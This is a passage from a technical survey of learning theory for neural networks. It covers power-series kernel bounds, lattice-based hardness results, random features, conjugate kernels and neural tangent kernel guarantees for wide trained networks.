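A unit in the next layer receives a weighted sum of such outputs. The absolute weights add up to at most L, so by the triangle inequality the norm of the sum is at most L times the largest norm of any single output. This bound does not depend on the number of neurons. It would if only the Euclidean length of the weight vector were limited, because m equal weights of 1/√m have length 1 but add up to √m.

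Passing through one layer therefore changes the norm bound from λ to

H(λ) = L · √(2β₀² + 4β₁²λ² + 8β₂²λ⁴ + …).

Applying H once per hidden layer, starting from λ = L, gives the bound for the whole network, which Zhang and colleagues call F(k, L). If F(k, L) is finite, every network in the class lies in the RKHS, so there is no approximation error. The number of examples needed is then of order F(k, L)²·log(1/δ)/ε².

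The limit on the sum of absolute weights suits sparse networks, in which each unit has few strong connections, but it is severe for ordinary dense layers. For example, a unit with 1,000 inputs and weights of about ±1/√1000 has a weight vector of length 1, but its absolute weights add up to about 32.

### Quadratic activations and smooth versions of the usual ones

For the quadratic activation σ(a) = a², the only nonzero coefficient is β₂ = 1. The sum under the square root is then 8λ⁴, so

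H(λ) = 2√2·Lλ².

The paper prints 2Lλ², which is too small by a factor of √2. For one hidden layer it also prints F = 2L², where its own recursion gives a cube and the correct value is 2√2·L³. Working through k layers with the corrected formula gives

F(k, L) = (2√2)^(2^k − 1) · L^(2^(k+1) − 1).

This is still below the general bound of (2L)^(2^(k+1) − 1) in the paper, so the slips do not affect its conclusions.

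The power of L in the corrected formula is the largest output that a network in the class can produce, since each layer squares its input and multiplies it by up to L. Larger outputs require more examples under any kernel. The other factor is the overhead added by this kernel, which depends only on depth. With L = 1, the squared norm is 8 for one hidden layer, 512 for two and about 2.1 million for three. At ε = 0.1 and ignoring constants, learning then takes 800, about 51,000 and about 210 million examples. The method is practical for one or two layers, but the number of examples grows doubly exponentially with depth.

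The sigmoid and the rectified linear unit do not have power series that converge everywhere, so Zhang and colleagues replace them with similar smooth functions. The sigmoid's replacement is a rescaled error function, σ(a) = (1 + erf(√π·a))/2, which has slope 1 at zero. Its integral, the smoothed hinge, replaces the rectified linear unit and looks like it with a rounded corner. Both replacements have series that converge for every a, and therefore finite norms, but their bounds on H(λ) contain the factor exp(2πλ²).

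With one hidden layer and L = 1, summing the series for the error function gives a squared norm of about 1,000. Raising L to 3 increases this to about 10⁴⁶. For the quadratic activation, the same change increases the squared norm from 8 to 5,832. Adding a layer increases the norm even more, because the norm from one layer appears in the exponent for the next. With two hidden layers and L = 1, the recursion gives a squared norm of about 10⁵⁵⁰⁰.

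These norms are so large partly because the RKHS has to contain the error function exactly. For a single unit, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give a bound on the squared norm that grows like exp(4πL²) for the exact error function, but only like exp(7L·log(2L/ε)) for a polynomial within ε of the sigmoid. For whole networks, Zhang and colleagues describe a method that also allows an approximation error, using a deep network with quadratic activations. For fixed k and L, its sample size is quasi-polynomial in 1/ε, meaning that the exponent grows like a power of log(1/ε), but the bound then also depends on the number of input coordinates.

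A referee for ICML, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, called the proof "quite elegant" but the bounds "too large to make them meaningful". That criticism is hard to dispute for the worst-case bounds on sigmoid-like networks. The kernel can still be useful, however. Zhang and colleagues obtained low error rates on handwritten digits with the norm capped at just 100.

### Why no learner can avoid a high cost

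Under the same lattice assumption that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use in their hardness result for a single unit, Zhang and colleagues prove that no method can learn networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid-like units in time polynomial in L. Their proof turns a network learner into a learner for intersections of halfspaces.

A halfspace is the set of inputs on one side of a flat boundary. An input belongs to the intersection of T halfspaces if it lies on the right side of all T boundaries. Let every input coordinate be −1 or +1, and let each boundary have whole-number coefficients, offset by 1/2 so that no input falls on it. Every input is then at least a fixed amount on one side or the other. Multiplying the coefficients by a large enough number pushes a sigmoid-like unit close to 0 or 1. Specifically, σₜ, the output of the unit for halfspace t, is at least 1 − 1/(4T) for inputs inside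 that halfspace and at most 1/(4T) for inputs outside it. Zhang and colleagues combine the T units into the network

N(x) = 4(σ₁ + … + σ_T) − (4T − 2).

If x lies in all T halfspaces, the sum is at least T − 1/4 and the output is at least 1. If x lies outside at least one of them, the sum is at most T − 1 + 1/(4T) and the output is at most −2 + 1/T ≤ −1. The network therefore has zero hinge loss when the labels indicate whether x is in the intersection.

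The weights of this network grow only polynomially with the number of input coordinates d, so a learner with running time polynomial in L would also run in time polynomial in d. Its hinge loss would be at most ε, because the network's loss is zero. The error rate is never larger than the hinge loss, so the learner would predict membership in the intersection with an error rate of at most ε. Klivans and Sherstov proved in 2006 that no algorithm can do this in polynomial time when T grows like any fixed positive power of d, unless the lattice problem has a polynomial-time solution. The argument also covers ReLU-like activations, because the difference σ(a) − σ(a − 1) behaves like a sigmoid.

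A single unit needs a different argument because it cannot represent an intersection. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use the requirement that their learner handle labels that no unit fits. Every input outside the intersection lies outside at least one of the T halfspaces, so some halfspace correctly rejects at least 1/T of these inputs. It also accepts everything in the intersection. If one label is clearly more common, always predicting it beats guessing. Otherwise, this halfspace is right slightly more than half the time, so a learner that does nearly as well as the best halfspace also beats guessing slightly. Boosting, a standard method for combining many weak predictors into an accurate one, then learns the whole intersection.

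Both proofs apply to any learner, including a neural network trained by gradient descent. A trained network would also fail on the distributions in the proofs, so these kernels' exponential running time is not by itself evidence that networks are better. The proofs leave a gap because they exclude a running time polynomial in L, whereas the upper bounds are exponential in L or worse. Another ICML referee pointed out that when L grows only like the logarithm of d, the kernel method is inefficient, but the hardness result does not exclude an efficient algorithm.

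### The lattice assumption after November 2026

A lattice is the set of all integer combinations of n given vectors. The unique-shortest-vector problem is to find the shortest nonzero vector in a lattice, given that it is shorter than any lattice vector not parallel to it by a factor of about n^1.5. Klivans and Sherstov assume that no polynomial-time algorithm solves this problem for every such lattice.

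In November 2026, Anthropic published new results about related lattice problems, including an attack. CIRG, a review group of cryptographers, describes the attack in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) as a quantum algorithm for certain problems on module lattices. For a fixed rank, it runs in n^O(log n) time, where n here is the degree of the algebraic structure. This quasi-polynomial running time eventually exceeds every polynomial but is far below exponential.

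Module lattices are structured, meaning they have special algebraic properties that generic lattices lack and that make cryptography more efficient (Ryan, 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*). The new attack exploits those properties. The assumption behind the learning results concerns the hardest lattices, which can remain as hard as before even when there is an algorithm for a special family. CIRG also reports that Anthropic found no better quantum attack on the main cryptosystems built on unstructured lattices, and no better classical attack on those built on either kind of lattice. Some of Anthropic's other results strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured lattices. CIRG does not name the unique-shortest-vector problem, but nothing in its statement contradicts the assumption.

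There has also been progress on unstructured lattice problems. Hu (2026), in *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples*, gives an algorithm for distinguishing noisy linear equations from random ones, a central problem in lattice cryptography. For the noise levels it covers, the algorithm runs in time 2 to a power of order n/ln ln n. This is only slightly below exponential, since ln ln n is about 1.9 for n = 1,000, and it is far from the polynomial time that the assumption excludes.

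Neither hardness proof uses the Exponential Time Hypothesis (the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time), which OpenAI refuted in October 2026. CIRG mentions slightly subexponential classical attacks that rely on this refutation, but these also target structured lattices. If someone found a polynomial-time algorithm for the unique-shortest-vector problem, the hardness proofs would no longer establish hardness, but the kernel guarantees would still hold because they assume nothing about lattices.

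### Learning efficiently outside the worst case

The hardness proofs require activations that behave like a step or a ramp, weights that grow with the problem size, and an unfavourable distribution of inputs. Several results give better guarantees for cases where one of these conditions does not hold.

*On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks* (Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir, 2014) shows, by Zhang and colleagues' account, that networks with quadratic activations can match sigmoid networks if they are wide and deep enough. Training a deep quadratic network is still hard, so the method learns over all polynomials up to a certain degree, which is a convex problem. For a fixed depth and weight bound, the running time is polynomial in the number of inputs d and quasi-polynomial in 1/ε. But the power of d is large, and Zhang and colleagues judge the method impractical unless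 d is small. A polynomial of degree 8 in 784 pixels has more than 10¹⁸ coefficients. The paper also gives a practical algorithm that directly trains quadratic networks with one or two hidden layers.

*Reliably Learning the ReLU in Polynomial Time* (Goel, Kanade, Klivans and Thaler, 2017) kept the rectified linear unit but fixed the length of its weight vector at 1. On inputs of length 1, the paper's algorithm runs in time polynomial in d and exponential only in 1/ε. The norm formula for monomials shows why. A rough approximation of the rectified linear unit needs only a small norm. For example, the polynomial 1/16 + a/2 + a²/2 stays within 1/16 of max(0, a) for all a from −1 to 1, and its squared norm under the kernel 1/(1 − x·x′/2) is only about 1.5. Greater accuracy can require a much larger norm, because smooth polynomials fit the kink at zero badly. The best possible error shrinks only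 in proportion to 1/degree, so an error of ε needs a degree of order 1/ε, and the squared norm can grow exponentially with the degree. If ε is no smaller than about 1/log d, the running time is still polynomial in d.

This does not contradict the hardness results. A rectified linear unit with a weight vector of length L equals L times a unit with a weight vector of length 1, so the approximation of the length-1 unit must be L times as accurate to give the same final error. The resources required then grow exponentially in L/ε.

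One can also restrict the distribution of inputs. In 2005, Kalai, Klivans, Mansour and Servedio used low-degree polynomials to learn halfspaces with noisy labels when the inputs are uniform over the unit ball. Their method needs no margin, but its running time is of order d^(1/ε⁴), up to a polynomial, which is about d^10,000 when ε = 0.1. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who discuss this work, say that the kernel 1/(1 − x·x′/2) achieves the same bound with no change to the algorithm.

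In *Eigenvalue Decay Implies Polynomial-Time Learnability for Neural Networks*, Goel and Klivans (2017) assume that the eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … of a kernel matrix shrink quickly. The matrix contains the kernel values between n training inputs, divided by n, so one can check the assumption on real inputs without the labels. The eigenvalues measure how far the inputs' feature vectors extend in successive perpendicular directions. When the eigenvalues shrink quickly, the data occupy few directions, even though the feature space is infinite-dimensional.

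If we drop every part of a norm-B function's weight vector outside the first r directions, its predictions on the sample change by a mean square of at most B²·λᵣ₊₁. Keeping only r directions is therefore accurate enough once λᵣ₊₁ is below ε²/B². If λᵢ equals e^(−i), then r is about log(B²/ε²), so the norm enters only through its logarithm, as the volume of good weights does in a PAC-Bayes bound. For the sigmoid with L = 3 and ε = 0.1, B² was 4.4 × 10³⁸, but r would be only about 94, and a linear predictor with 94 features needs thousands of examples rather than 10⁴⁴.

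Goel and Klivans prove a guarantee of this type for the squared loss. Their algorithm selects a small subset of training examples whose kernel functions cover nearly all the important directions, then fits a predictor using only those functions. The predictor has a short description, which limits how badly it can overfit. The result covers networks of rectified linear units and holds for any labels. The kernel is still fixed, because the selection depends only on the inputs.

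The benefit depends heavily on how fast the eigenvalues decay. If λᵢ equals i^(−p), r is about (B²/ε²)^(1/p). In the same example, r is about 12,000 for p = 10 but 2 × 10²⁰ for p = 2. Goel and Klivans point out that eigenvalue decay occurs in common datasets, so the assumption is more realistic than a uniform distribution. But inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions do not satisfy it in a useful form. Their eigenvalues stay level across all d directions of degree one, then drop to a lower level that extends over about d²/2 directions of degree two. For 784 pixels, that second level has about 300,000 directions. The guarantee is useful when the inputs vary mostly along far fewer directions than they have coordinates.

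## Random features and the kernel of a network at initialisation

Goel and Klivans shorten a kernel predictor by keeping only a few well-chosen training examples. Random features shorten it by fixing a network's hidden weights at random, independently of the data, and fitting only the output weights. As the number of hidden units grows, the method approaches a kernel method whose kernel depends on the architecture, the activation and the distribution of the random weights. The same kernel describes an ordinary network before training, and in 2017 it led to a guarantee for the standard way of training deep networks.

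### Draw, freeze and fit

*Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (Rahimi and Recht, 2007) introduced random features to speed up kernel methods on large datasets. The features approximate kernels that depend only on the difference x − x′, such as the Gaussian kernel. For the Gaussian kernel, each feature is √2·cos(w·x + b), with w drawn from a Gaussian distribution and b uniformly between 0 and 2π. Averaging the product of the feature's values at x and x′ over b gives cos(w·(x − x′)), and averaging that over w gives the Gaussian kernel exactly.

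In general, let ψ(x, w) be the output of one hidden unit with weights w, and draw m weight vectors w₁, …, wₘ from a distribution p. The kernel of the resulting m features is

(1/m)·[ψ(x, w₁)ψ(x′, w₁) + … + ψ(x, wₘ)ψ(x′, wₘ)].

This is an average of m independent terms, and each has the same expected value,

K(x, x′) = ∫ ψ(x, w) ψ(x′, w) p(w) dw.

Here ψ is usually a single unit, whereas in Heinemann and colleagues' kernel it was a whole network. The average converges to K by the law of large numbers, and Daniely (2019) works out how fast in *Neural Networks Learning and Memorization with (almost) no Over-Parameterization*. If ψ is at most 1 in absolute value, 2·log(2/δ)/ε² features are enough for the average to be within ε of K(x, x′) for a given pair of inputs, with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, that is about 4,200 features, whatever the dimension of the inputs.

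Every function in the RKHS is an average f(x) = ∫ β(w) ψ(x, w) p(w) dw for some weighting β, and its RKHS norm B is the smallest possible root mean square of β. With this smallest β, if the jth of m random features has output weight β(wⱼ)/m, the weighted sum of the features has mean f(x) and variance at most B²/m. About B²/ε² features are therefore enough for a typical error of ε.

When ψ is a whole network and the good weights have probability p₀, B² can be as large as 1/p₀. Drawing features at random is then no more practical than guessing weights and checking whether they work.

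### One error for the examples and one for the features

The argument so far uses β, which the learner does not know. Rahimi and Recht (2008), in *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks*, prove a guarantee for output weights fitted to data. With n examples, m features no larger than 1 in size, and a loss that changes by at most G per unit of prediction, the predictor's risk exceeds the best in a comparison class by at most a constant times

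GC·√log(1/δ)·(1/√n + 1/√m).

The 1/√n term is the usual error due to learning from a finite sample. The 1/√m term is the error due to using only m features, and more data does not reduce it.

The comparison class contains the functions ∫ α(w) ψ(x, w) dw with |α(w)| ≤ C·p(w) for every w, so a function in the class cannot put a large weight on a feature that is unlikely to be drawn. Since β = α/p, C limits the largest value of |β|, while the RKHS norm limits only its root mean square. For a weighting spread evenly over a region of probability p₀, the root mean square is 1/√p₀ but the largest value is 1/p₀, which is much larger when p₀ is small.

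With the explicit constants from the proof, for the hinge loss with C = 10 and δ = 0.01, about 1.3 million examples reduce the sampling term to 0.1, and about 163,000 features reduce the other term to 0.1. Both bounds then hold together with probability at least 98%. The guarantee compares the predictor with one best function fixed before the draw, so it does not imply that the same random features approximate every function in the class at once.

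Rahimi and Recht also compared their method with AdaBoost, which chooses its features one by one to suit the data. Each random feature tested whether one randomly chosen coordinate exceeded a random threshold. They report that, on three classification tasks, the random version needed many more features than AdaBoost to reach almost the same accuracy, but was between ten and a thousand times faster.

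### How few features keep the full kernel's accuracy

Their bound suggests using about as many features as examples, since otherwise the 1/√m term is larger, but this would save little computation. Rudi and Rosasco (2016), in *Generalization Properties of Learning with Random Features*, show that far fewer features are enough for the squared loss. If the RKHS contains a best predictor, order √n·log n features give an excess risk of order 1/√n, the same rate as the full kernel method. For a million examples this is about 14,000 features, ignoring constants, so the feature matrix has 14 billion entries, compared with a trillion for the kernel matrix.

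The penalty in the fitting step helps explain why √n is a natural choice for the number of random features. Rudi and Rosasco set the penalty's strength λ to 1/√n. The fit then suppresses directions of feature space in which the data have an eigenvalue well below 1/√n, so random features need not reproduce them accurately. The eigenvalues sum to the average of K(x, x), so if that average is at most 1, no more than √n of them can exceed 1/√n.

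On easier problems the full kernel's error falls faster than 1/√n, and matching it can take more features. For instance, if the eigenvalues shrink extremely fast but the target is only as smooth as membership of the RKHS requires, the error falls like 1/n and the theorem requires order n features. If the target is also smoother, √n features are again enough. Sampling the features that matter for the data more often would reduce the number further, in the best case to a constant. However, that sampling distribution depends on the unknown distribution of the inputs, and Rudi and Rosasco describe their construction as theoretical. They prove no lower bound on the number of features, but in simulations with 1,000 to 10,000 examples, the number needed to come within 5% of the full kernel's excess risk followed their formula closely.

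None of this reduces the amount of data needed. The worst-case bound for a sigmoid of slope 3 required n = 10⁴⁴ examples, and for a target with a norm that large, √n is still 10²².

Nguyen and Mücke (2026), in *Random Features for Operator-Valued Kernels*, extend the result from penalised fitting to a family of methods that includes gradient descent, where early stopping replaces the penalty. In the basic case, about √n steps and √n·log n features are enough. Their theorem also covers outputs that are functions, and targets outside the RKHS. For targets outside the RKHS, their formula gives a larger number of features than in the basic case, although their discussion describes it as smaller. When nothing is known about the eigenvalues, the number is of order n^(1/(2r+1))·log n, where r measures the target's smoothness and is 1/2 for a target just inside the RKHS. At r = 1/4, this is n^(2/3)·log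 n features instead of n^(1/2)·log n, while the squared error falls only like n^(−1/3).

These formulas assume that the user knows how smooth the target is. *A Smoothed Discrepancy Principle for Random Feature Methods and Neural Networks* (Nguyen and Mücke, 2026) instead uses the data to choose the number of features and when to stop the fit. The procedure tries increasing numbers of features. For each, it runs the fit until the remaining training error, smoothed at several scales, is no larger than noise alone would leave. It stops adding features once their number m exceeds about n·log n divided by the effective number of directions that the fit uses. The procedure attains the best possible rate without knowledge of the smoothness or the eigenvalue decay, but the noise level must be known or estimated. In simulations with d-dimensional inputs, it typically settled on about d√n features,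 and adding more hardly changed the test error.

### The kernel of an infinitely wide layer

The limit of infinitely many random units was known well before random features were used to save computation. In the 1990s Radford Neal showed that the output of a one-hidden-layer network with independent random weights becomes a Gaussian process as the width grows. In this limit, the outputs at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution, and the covariance between the outputs at x and x′ is the kernel K(x, x′). Christopher Williams then derived this covariance in closed form for some activations.

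Cho and Saul (2009), in *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning*, did the same for a family that includes the threshold unit and the rectified linear unit, with Gaussian weights. They called the results arc-cosine kernels because they depend on the angle θ between the inputs. For threshold units the kernel is 1 − θ/π, which is twice the function H. For rectified linear units it is

K(x, x′) = (1/π)·‖x‖·‖x′‖·(sin θ + (π − θ)·cos θ).

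The derivation for inputs of length 1 again uses the plane that contains both. The part of w in this plane has a uniformly random direction φ and an average squared length of 2. The unit's outputs on the two inputs are proportional to cos φ and cos(φ − θ), which are both positive on an arc of length π − θ. Integrating cos φ·cos(φ − θ) over this arc gives ½(sin θ + (π − θ)·cos θ). Dividing by 2π, multiplying by the average squared length, and doubling as in Cho and Saul's definition gives the formula. It equals 1 for identical inputs, 1/π ≈ 0.32 for perpendicular ones and 0 for opposite ones.

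Applying the formula once per layer gives the kernel of a deeper network. With infinitely many units in the first layer, the inner product of two hidden vectors is the same for every random draw of the weights, so the second layer receives two vectors at a fixed angle. For inputs of length 1, the cosine of this angle is the first layer's kernel value. Two perpendicular inputs have a kernel value of 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three. With threshold units, the values are 1/2 after one layer and 2/3 after two. These are twice the values for Heinemann and colleagues' network with 40 units in its first layer, which are 1/4 and roughly 1/3. Their kernel requires a sum over patterns of zeros and ones, but with infinite width a single substitution into the formula is enough.

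Cho and Saul tested the kernels on two tasks that other researchers had designed to favour deep networks. One task was to recognise whether a white region in an image was convex. Classifiers using the kernels were trained on 8,000 images and had error rates between 17.15% and 20.51%, depending on the activation and the number of layers. The best earlier results were 19.13% for a Gaussian kernel and 18.63% for a deep belief network, a type of deep network common at the time. More layers often lowered the error, but only when the upper layers used rectified linear units.

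### From architectures to kernels

A fully connected network treats all input coordinates alike, while a convolutional network first combines neighbouring ones. Daniely, Frostig and Singer (2016), in *Toward Deeper Understanding of Neural Networks*, define kernels for both in the same way. They describe an architecture by a computation skeleton, an acyclic graph in which each non-input node has an activation function. They define the kernel directly from the skeleton, and they build a network of width r by replacing each non-input node with r copies, connected wherever the skeleton has an edge.

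The recipe starts from a single unit with Gaussian weights. For two inputs of length 1 with inner product ρ, the weighted sums w·x and w·x′ are Gaussian variables X and Y with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. The average product of the unit's outputs is therefore a function of ρ alone,

σ̂(ρ) = E[σ(X)σ(Y)].

The 2016 paper calls σ̂ the dual activation, and Daniely later renamed it the conjugate activation. The conjugate of the rectified linear unit, scaled by √2, is the arc-cosine formula. The conjugate of the activation exp(a − 1) is exp(ρ − 1), which is a Gaussian kernel on inputs of length 1. The kernel value at each node of the skeleton is σ̂ applied to the average of the kernel values at its incoming nodes. The value at the output node is the conjugate kernel.

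For example, (1, 1, 1, 1) agrees with both (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, 1, −1) in two coordinates out of four, so every fully connected skeleton gives the two pairs the same similarity. A convolutional kernel whose first layer uses the three windows of two adjacent coordinates also depends on where the inputs differ. In the first pair, the windows agree in two, one and zero coordinates, so with rectified linear units their kernel values are 1, 0.32 and 0, which average 0.44. In the second pair, every window agrees in one coordinate, so the average is 0.32.

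Architecture also affects which functions have a small norm. Daniely and colleagues show that, for inputs with n coordinates each equal to −1 or +1, any function of norm at most n in the space of a fully connected kernel is close to a polynomial of degree two. With a convolutional layer and exponential activations, more complicated functions can have a small norm if they are local. An average of functions with values between −1 and 1, each depending on a fixed number of adjacent coordinates, has a norm of only order √n.

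They then bound the width at which a randomly initialised network represents this space. With rectified linear units, on the order of depth²/ε² copies per node, up to logarithmic factors, bring a kernel value within ε of its limit, provided ε is at most about 1/depth. Their bound requires on the order of B⁴·depth²/ε⁴ copies to match the loss of every function of norm B to within ε by changing only the output weights. With B = 10 and ε = 0.1, B⁴/ε⁴ is 100 million, whereas approximating one fixed function with a single hidden layer needs B²/ε², which is 10,000. For smooth bounded activations, the bounds also grow exponentially with depth.

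### Training all the layers

Since fitting the output weights is a convex problem, a wide random network is a good starting point for learning functions with a small norm in the conjugate kernel's space. But ordinary training also moves the hidden weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), for example, repeatedly takes a small batch of examples and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the batch's loss. *SGD Learns the Conjugate Kernel Class of the Network* (Daniely, 2017) proves that SGD still learns these functions if the network is wide enough.

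Suppose the output weights start at zero, the hidden weights are random, and the loss is convex with a slope of at most 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the initial weights, the network at some step of training has an expected risk within ε of the lowest risk of any function of norm B in the conjugate kernel's space. This holds for any distribution of inputs and labels. With the largest step size the theorem allows, the number of steps is of order B²/ε² and the width is of order B⁶/ε⁴, times a logarithm and factors that depend on the architecture. Both are polynomial in B and 1/ε, but B = 10 and ε = 0.1 give a width of 10¹⁰ before those factors.

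The proof begins with the random network, for which some vector of output weights performs almost as well as the target function. This vector has length only about B/√r, because each of the r units contributes a small part of the output. If SGD changed only the output weights, standard results for convex problems would guarantee success. The gradient for a hidden weight is proportional to the output weights that follow it, so the hidden units change slowly in a wide network. Daniely shows that they change too little during training to make the good output vector much worse, so the convex argument still applies.

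SGD therefore learns constant-degree polynomials with polynomially bounded coefficients in polynomial time. This holds for fully connected networks with two to about log n layers, where n is the number of inputs. With enough width and time, SGD can also learn any continuous function. If the output weights start at random values instead of zero, the theorem covers only classification with a margin and guarantees success with probability at least 1/4.

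Zhang and colleagues built a power-series kernel whose space contains every network with bounded weights, so their guarantee compares the predictor with the best of those networks. Daniely's theorem covers SGD, the algorithm people use in practice, but compares its result with the best function of norm B in the kernel's own space. A function that the network could represent with other hidden weights may have a very large norm in that space, and the guarantee for matching it then requires a very large width. Daniely chose this comparison because hardness results make a guarantee for the whole network class unlikely.

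Daniely measures what this choice gives up by comparing capacities. The capacity of a class of functions is the number of examples the best algorithm needs to reach an error of at most 1/10 with probability 9/10. For a network with n inputs and one hidden layer of n rectified linear units, the class that SGD is guaranteed to learn has a capacity of order n^(1/3), while the class of all functions the network can represent has a capacity of order n². The cube root follows from the theorem because a class of norm B has a capacity of order B² and the required width grows like B⁶. For n = 1,000, ignoring constants, the two capacities are 10 and a million. Daniely challenged readers to prove that SGD learns some class whose capacity grows faster than n.

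A reviewer for NIPS, which accepted *SGD Learns the Conjugate Kernel Class of the Network* (2017), objected that the same result seemed easier to prove for SGD on the last layer alone. The reviewer added that training only the last layer does not perform well on difficult tasks, and that the theorem does not help to explain why training every layer is better. The proof supports this objection, because it shows that the hidden layers move too little to matter. The theorem does show that standard training, which updates every layer, can do as well as last-layer training. Another reviewer found the required width very demanding and said it grows as 1/ε², up to a logarithm. However, the width bound also contains the number of steps, and substituting that gives 1/ε⁴.

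Two years later Daniely greatly reduced the required width, but for a different kernel. The features in the 2019 paper are the gradients of the output with respect to the hidden weights, so each hidden unit supplies d features, one for each input coordinate, instead of one. If the inputs have length 1 and are spread fairly evenly over all directions, order B²/(dε²) hidden units are enough, up to logarithmic factors, and SGD takes on the order of B²/ε² steps. With d = 100, ε = 0.1 and a norm of 10 under this kernel, that is about 100 units. If the inputs are concentrated in one direction, the number rises to 10,000. For a network with n inputs and n hidden units, the guaranteed capacity is of order n², up to logarithmic factors, which meets the 2017 challenge for well-spread inputs.

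The result requires a special initialisation. Hidden units come in pairs with the same hidden weights and opposite output weights, so the network initially outputs zero. The output weights are also large, so tiny changes to the hidden weights are enough to fit the data. Daniely left standard initialisation and deeper networks as open problems.

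## Neural tangent kernel guarantees for trained wide networks

The gradient features in Daniely's 2019 paper give a special case of the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which determines how training changes a network's outputs. In a very wide network with the usual scaling, this kernel hardly changes during training, so gradient descent gives almost the same predictor as a kernel method, and the norm-based guarantee applies to the trained network itself.

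### The kernel inside gradient descent

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, followed a network's outputs during training instead of its weights. Take the squared loss, ½·Σᵢ(f(xᵢ, w) − yᵢ)², and let the weights move continuously in the direction of steepest descent. This is gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps. The weights change at the rate

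dw/dt = −Σᵢ (f(xᵢ, w) − yᵢ)·∇f(xᵢ, w),

where ∇f is the gradient with respect to the weights. By the chain rule, the output at any input x changes at the rate ⟨∇f(x, w), dw/dt⟩, which gives

df(x, w)/dt = −Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)·(f(xᵢ, w) − yᵢ), with K(x, x′) = ⟨∇f(x, w), ∇f(x′, w)⟩.

The derivation so far is exact. An error at one training input changes the prediction at x in proportion to the kernel K between that input and x. But K depends on the current weights, so it generally changes during training.

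The approximation is to expand the network to first order around its initial weights w₀:

f(x, w) ≈ f(x, w₀) + ⟨∇f(x, w₀), w − w₀⟩.

The right-hand side is linear in w, with the initial gradient as a fixed feature vector, so its kernel is constant during training. Let K be the matrix of kernel values between training inputs. The vector r of training errors satisfies dr/dt = −Kr, and its component along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue λ shrinks like e^(−λt). If all the eigenvalues are positive, the training loss goes to zero. If the network also starts with an output of zero everywhere, it converges to Σᵢ αᵢK(xᵢ, x) with α = K⁻¹y, which is the kernel regression solution with no penalty.

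Jacot and colleagues proved that this description becomes exact for fully connected networks with smooth activations as the layers become infinitely wide. The kernel at random initial weights tends to a fixed limit that depends only on the depth, the activation and the variance of the initial weights. It stays at that limit for any fixed training time. Each hidden unit changes less as the width grows, but the combined changes are large enough to fit the data.

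### Why the kernel barely moves

Consider a network with one hidden layer of m units,

f(x) = (1/√m)·Σᵣ aᵣσ(wᵣ·x),

where the output weights aᵣ are −1 or +1 at random and stay fixed, and each wᵣ starts as a standard Gaussian vector. For an input of length 1, moving a single wᵣ by a distance Δ changes the output by at most Δ/√m if σ has slope at most 1. If all m units move in a helpful direction, the output can change by about √m·Δ. To change the output by 1, each weight vector therefore has to move by only about 1/√m.

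With rectified linear units, the gradient depends on wᵣ only through whether the unit is on. Moving wᵣ by a distance Δ can switch the unit only if wᵣ·x was within Δ of zero, which has probability at most 0.8Δ. With 10,000 units and moves of 0.01, fewer than 1% of the units are likely to switch for a given input, so the kernel changes very little.

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that a model stays close to its linear approximation during training because of the scale of its output, not width as such. If the output starts at zero and is multiplied by a large number α, small changes to the weights are enough to fit the data. Over a fixed training time, the weights then move by order 1/α, and the scaled model stays within order 1/α of its linear approximation. They call this lazy training.

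Even a network with two weights can be lazy, meaning that its tangent kernel barely changes during training. An example is f(x) = α·v·w·x, trained on the single example x = 1, y = 1 from v = 1 and w = 0. Its tangent kernel at x = 1 is α²(v² + w²). Gradient flow keeps v² − w² equal to 1, and a perfect fit requires vw = 1/α, so training multiplies the kernel by √(1 + 4/α²). The kernel more than doubles for α = 1 but grows by only 2% for α = 10.

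Conversely, an infinitely wide network need not be lazy. If the sum over the m hidden units is scaled by 1/m instead of 1/√m, the units still move substantially during training, however large m is. Chizat and colleagues also trained networks to imitate a target network with three hidden units and 100-dimensional inputs. The test error increased with the scale of the initial weights and levelled off at the error of the linearised model. In this experiment, the kernel regime gave worse predictions, although it made training easy to analyse.

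### The kernel of one hidden layer

The limiting kernel has a simple formula for rectified linear units. Scale them by √2, as for the conjugate kernel, and train only the hidden weights. The gradient with respect to wᵣ is then aᵣ·√(2/m)·x if the unit is on for x, and zero otherwise. The inner product of the gradients at x and x′ is therefore x·x′ times twice the fraction of units that are on for both inputs. As the width grows, that fraction tends to 1/2 − θ/(2π), the probability that Heinemann and colleagues use as their kernel. For inputs of length 1 with inner product t, the result is

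K(x, x′) = t·(π − arccos t)/π.

This kernel equals 1 for identical inputs, 1/3 for inputs at 60 degrees, and 0 for perpendicular inputs. It is also 0 for opposite inputs, because no unit is active for both.

The gradient with respect to the output weights is the vector of hidden outputs, so training both layers adds the conjugate kernel to the tangent kernel. Perpendicular inputs then have a kernel value of 0.32, compared with 2 for identical ones. For deeper networks, Jacot and colleagues give a recursion that multiplies the previous layer's tangent kernel by the average product of the activation's slopes at the two inputs, then adds the current layer's conjugate kernel. With a second hidden layer, the value for perpendicular inputs is 0.32 × 0.60 + 0.49 ≈ 0.69, compared with 3 for identical ones.

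### A bound that one can compute before training

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, turned this description into a generalisation bound. They start from small random weights and train the hidden layer by gradient descent on the squared loss. The inputs have length 1, the labels are at most 1 in size, and the smallest eigenvalue λ₀ of the kernel matrix K must be positive, which holds if no two training inputs are parallel. The bound applies to any loss between 0 and 1 that is zero for a correct prediction and changes by at most 1 per unit of prediction. If the network is wide enough and trains for long enough, its expected loss on a new example is at most

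2·√(yᵀK⁻¹y/n),

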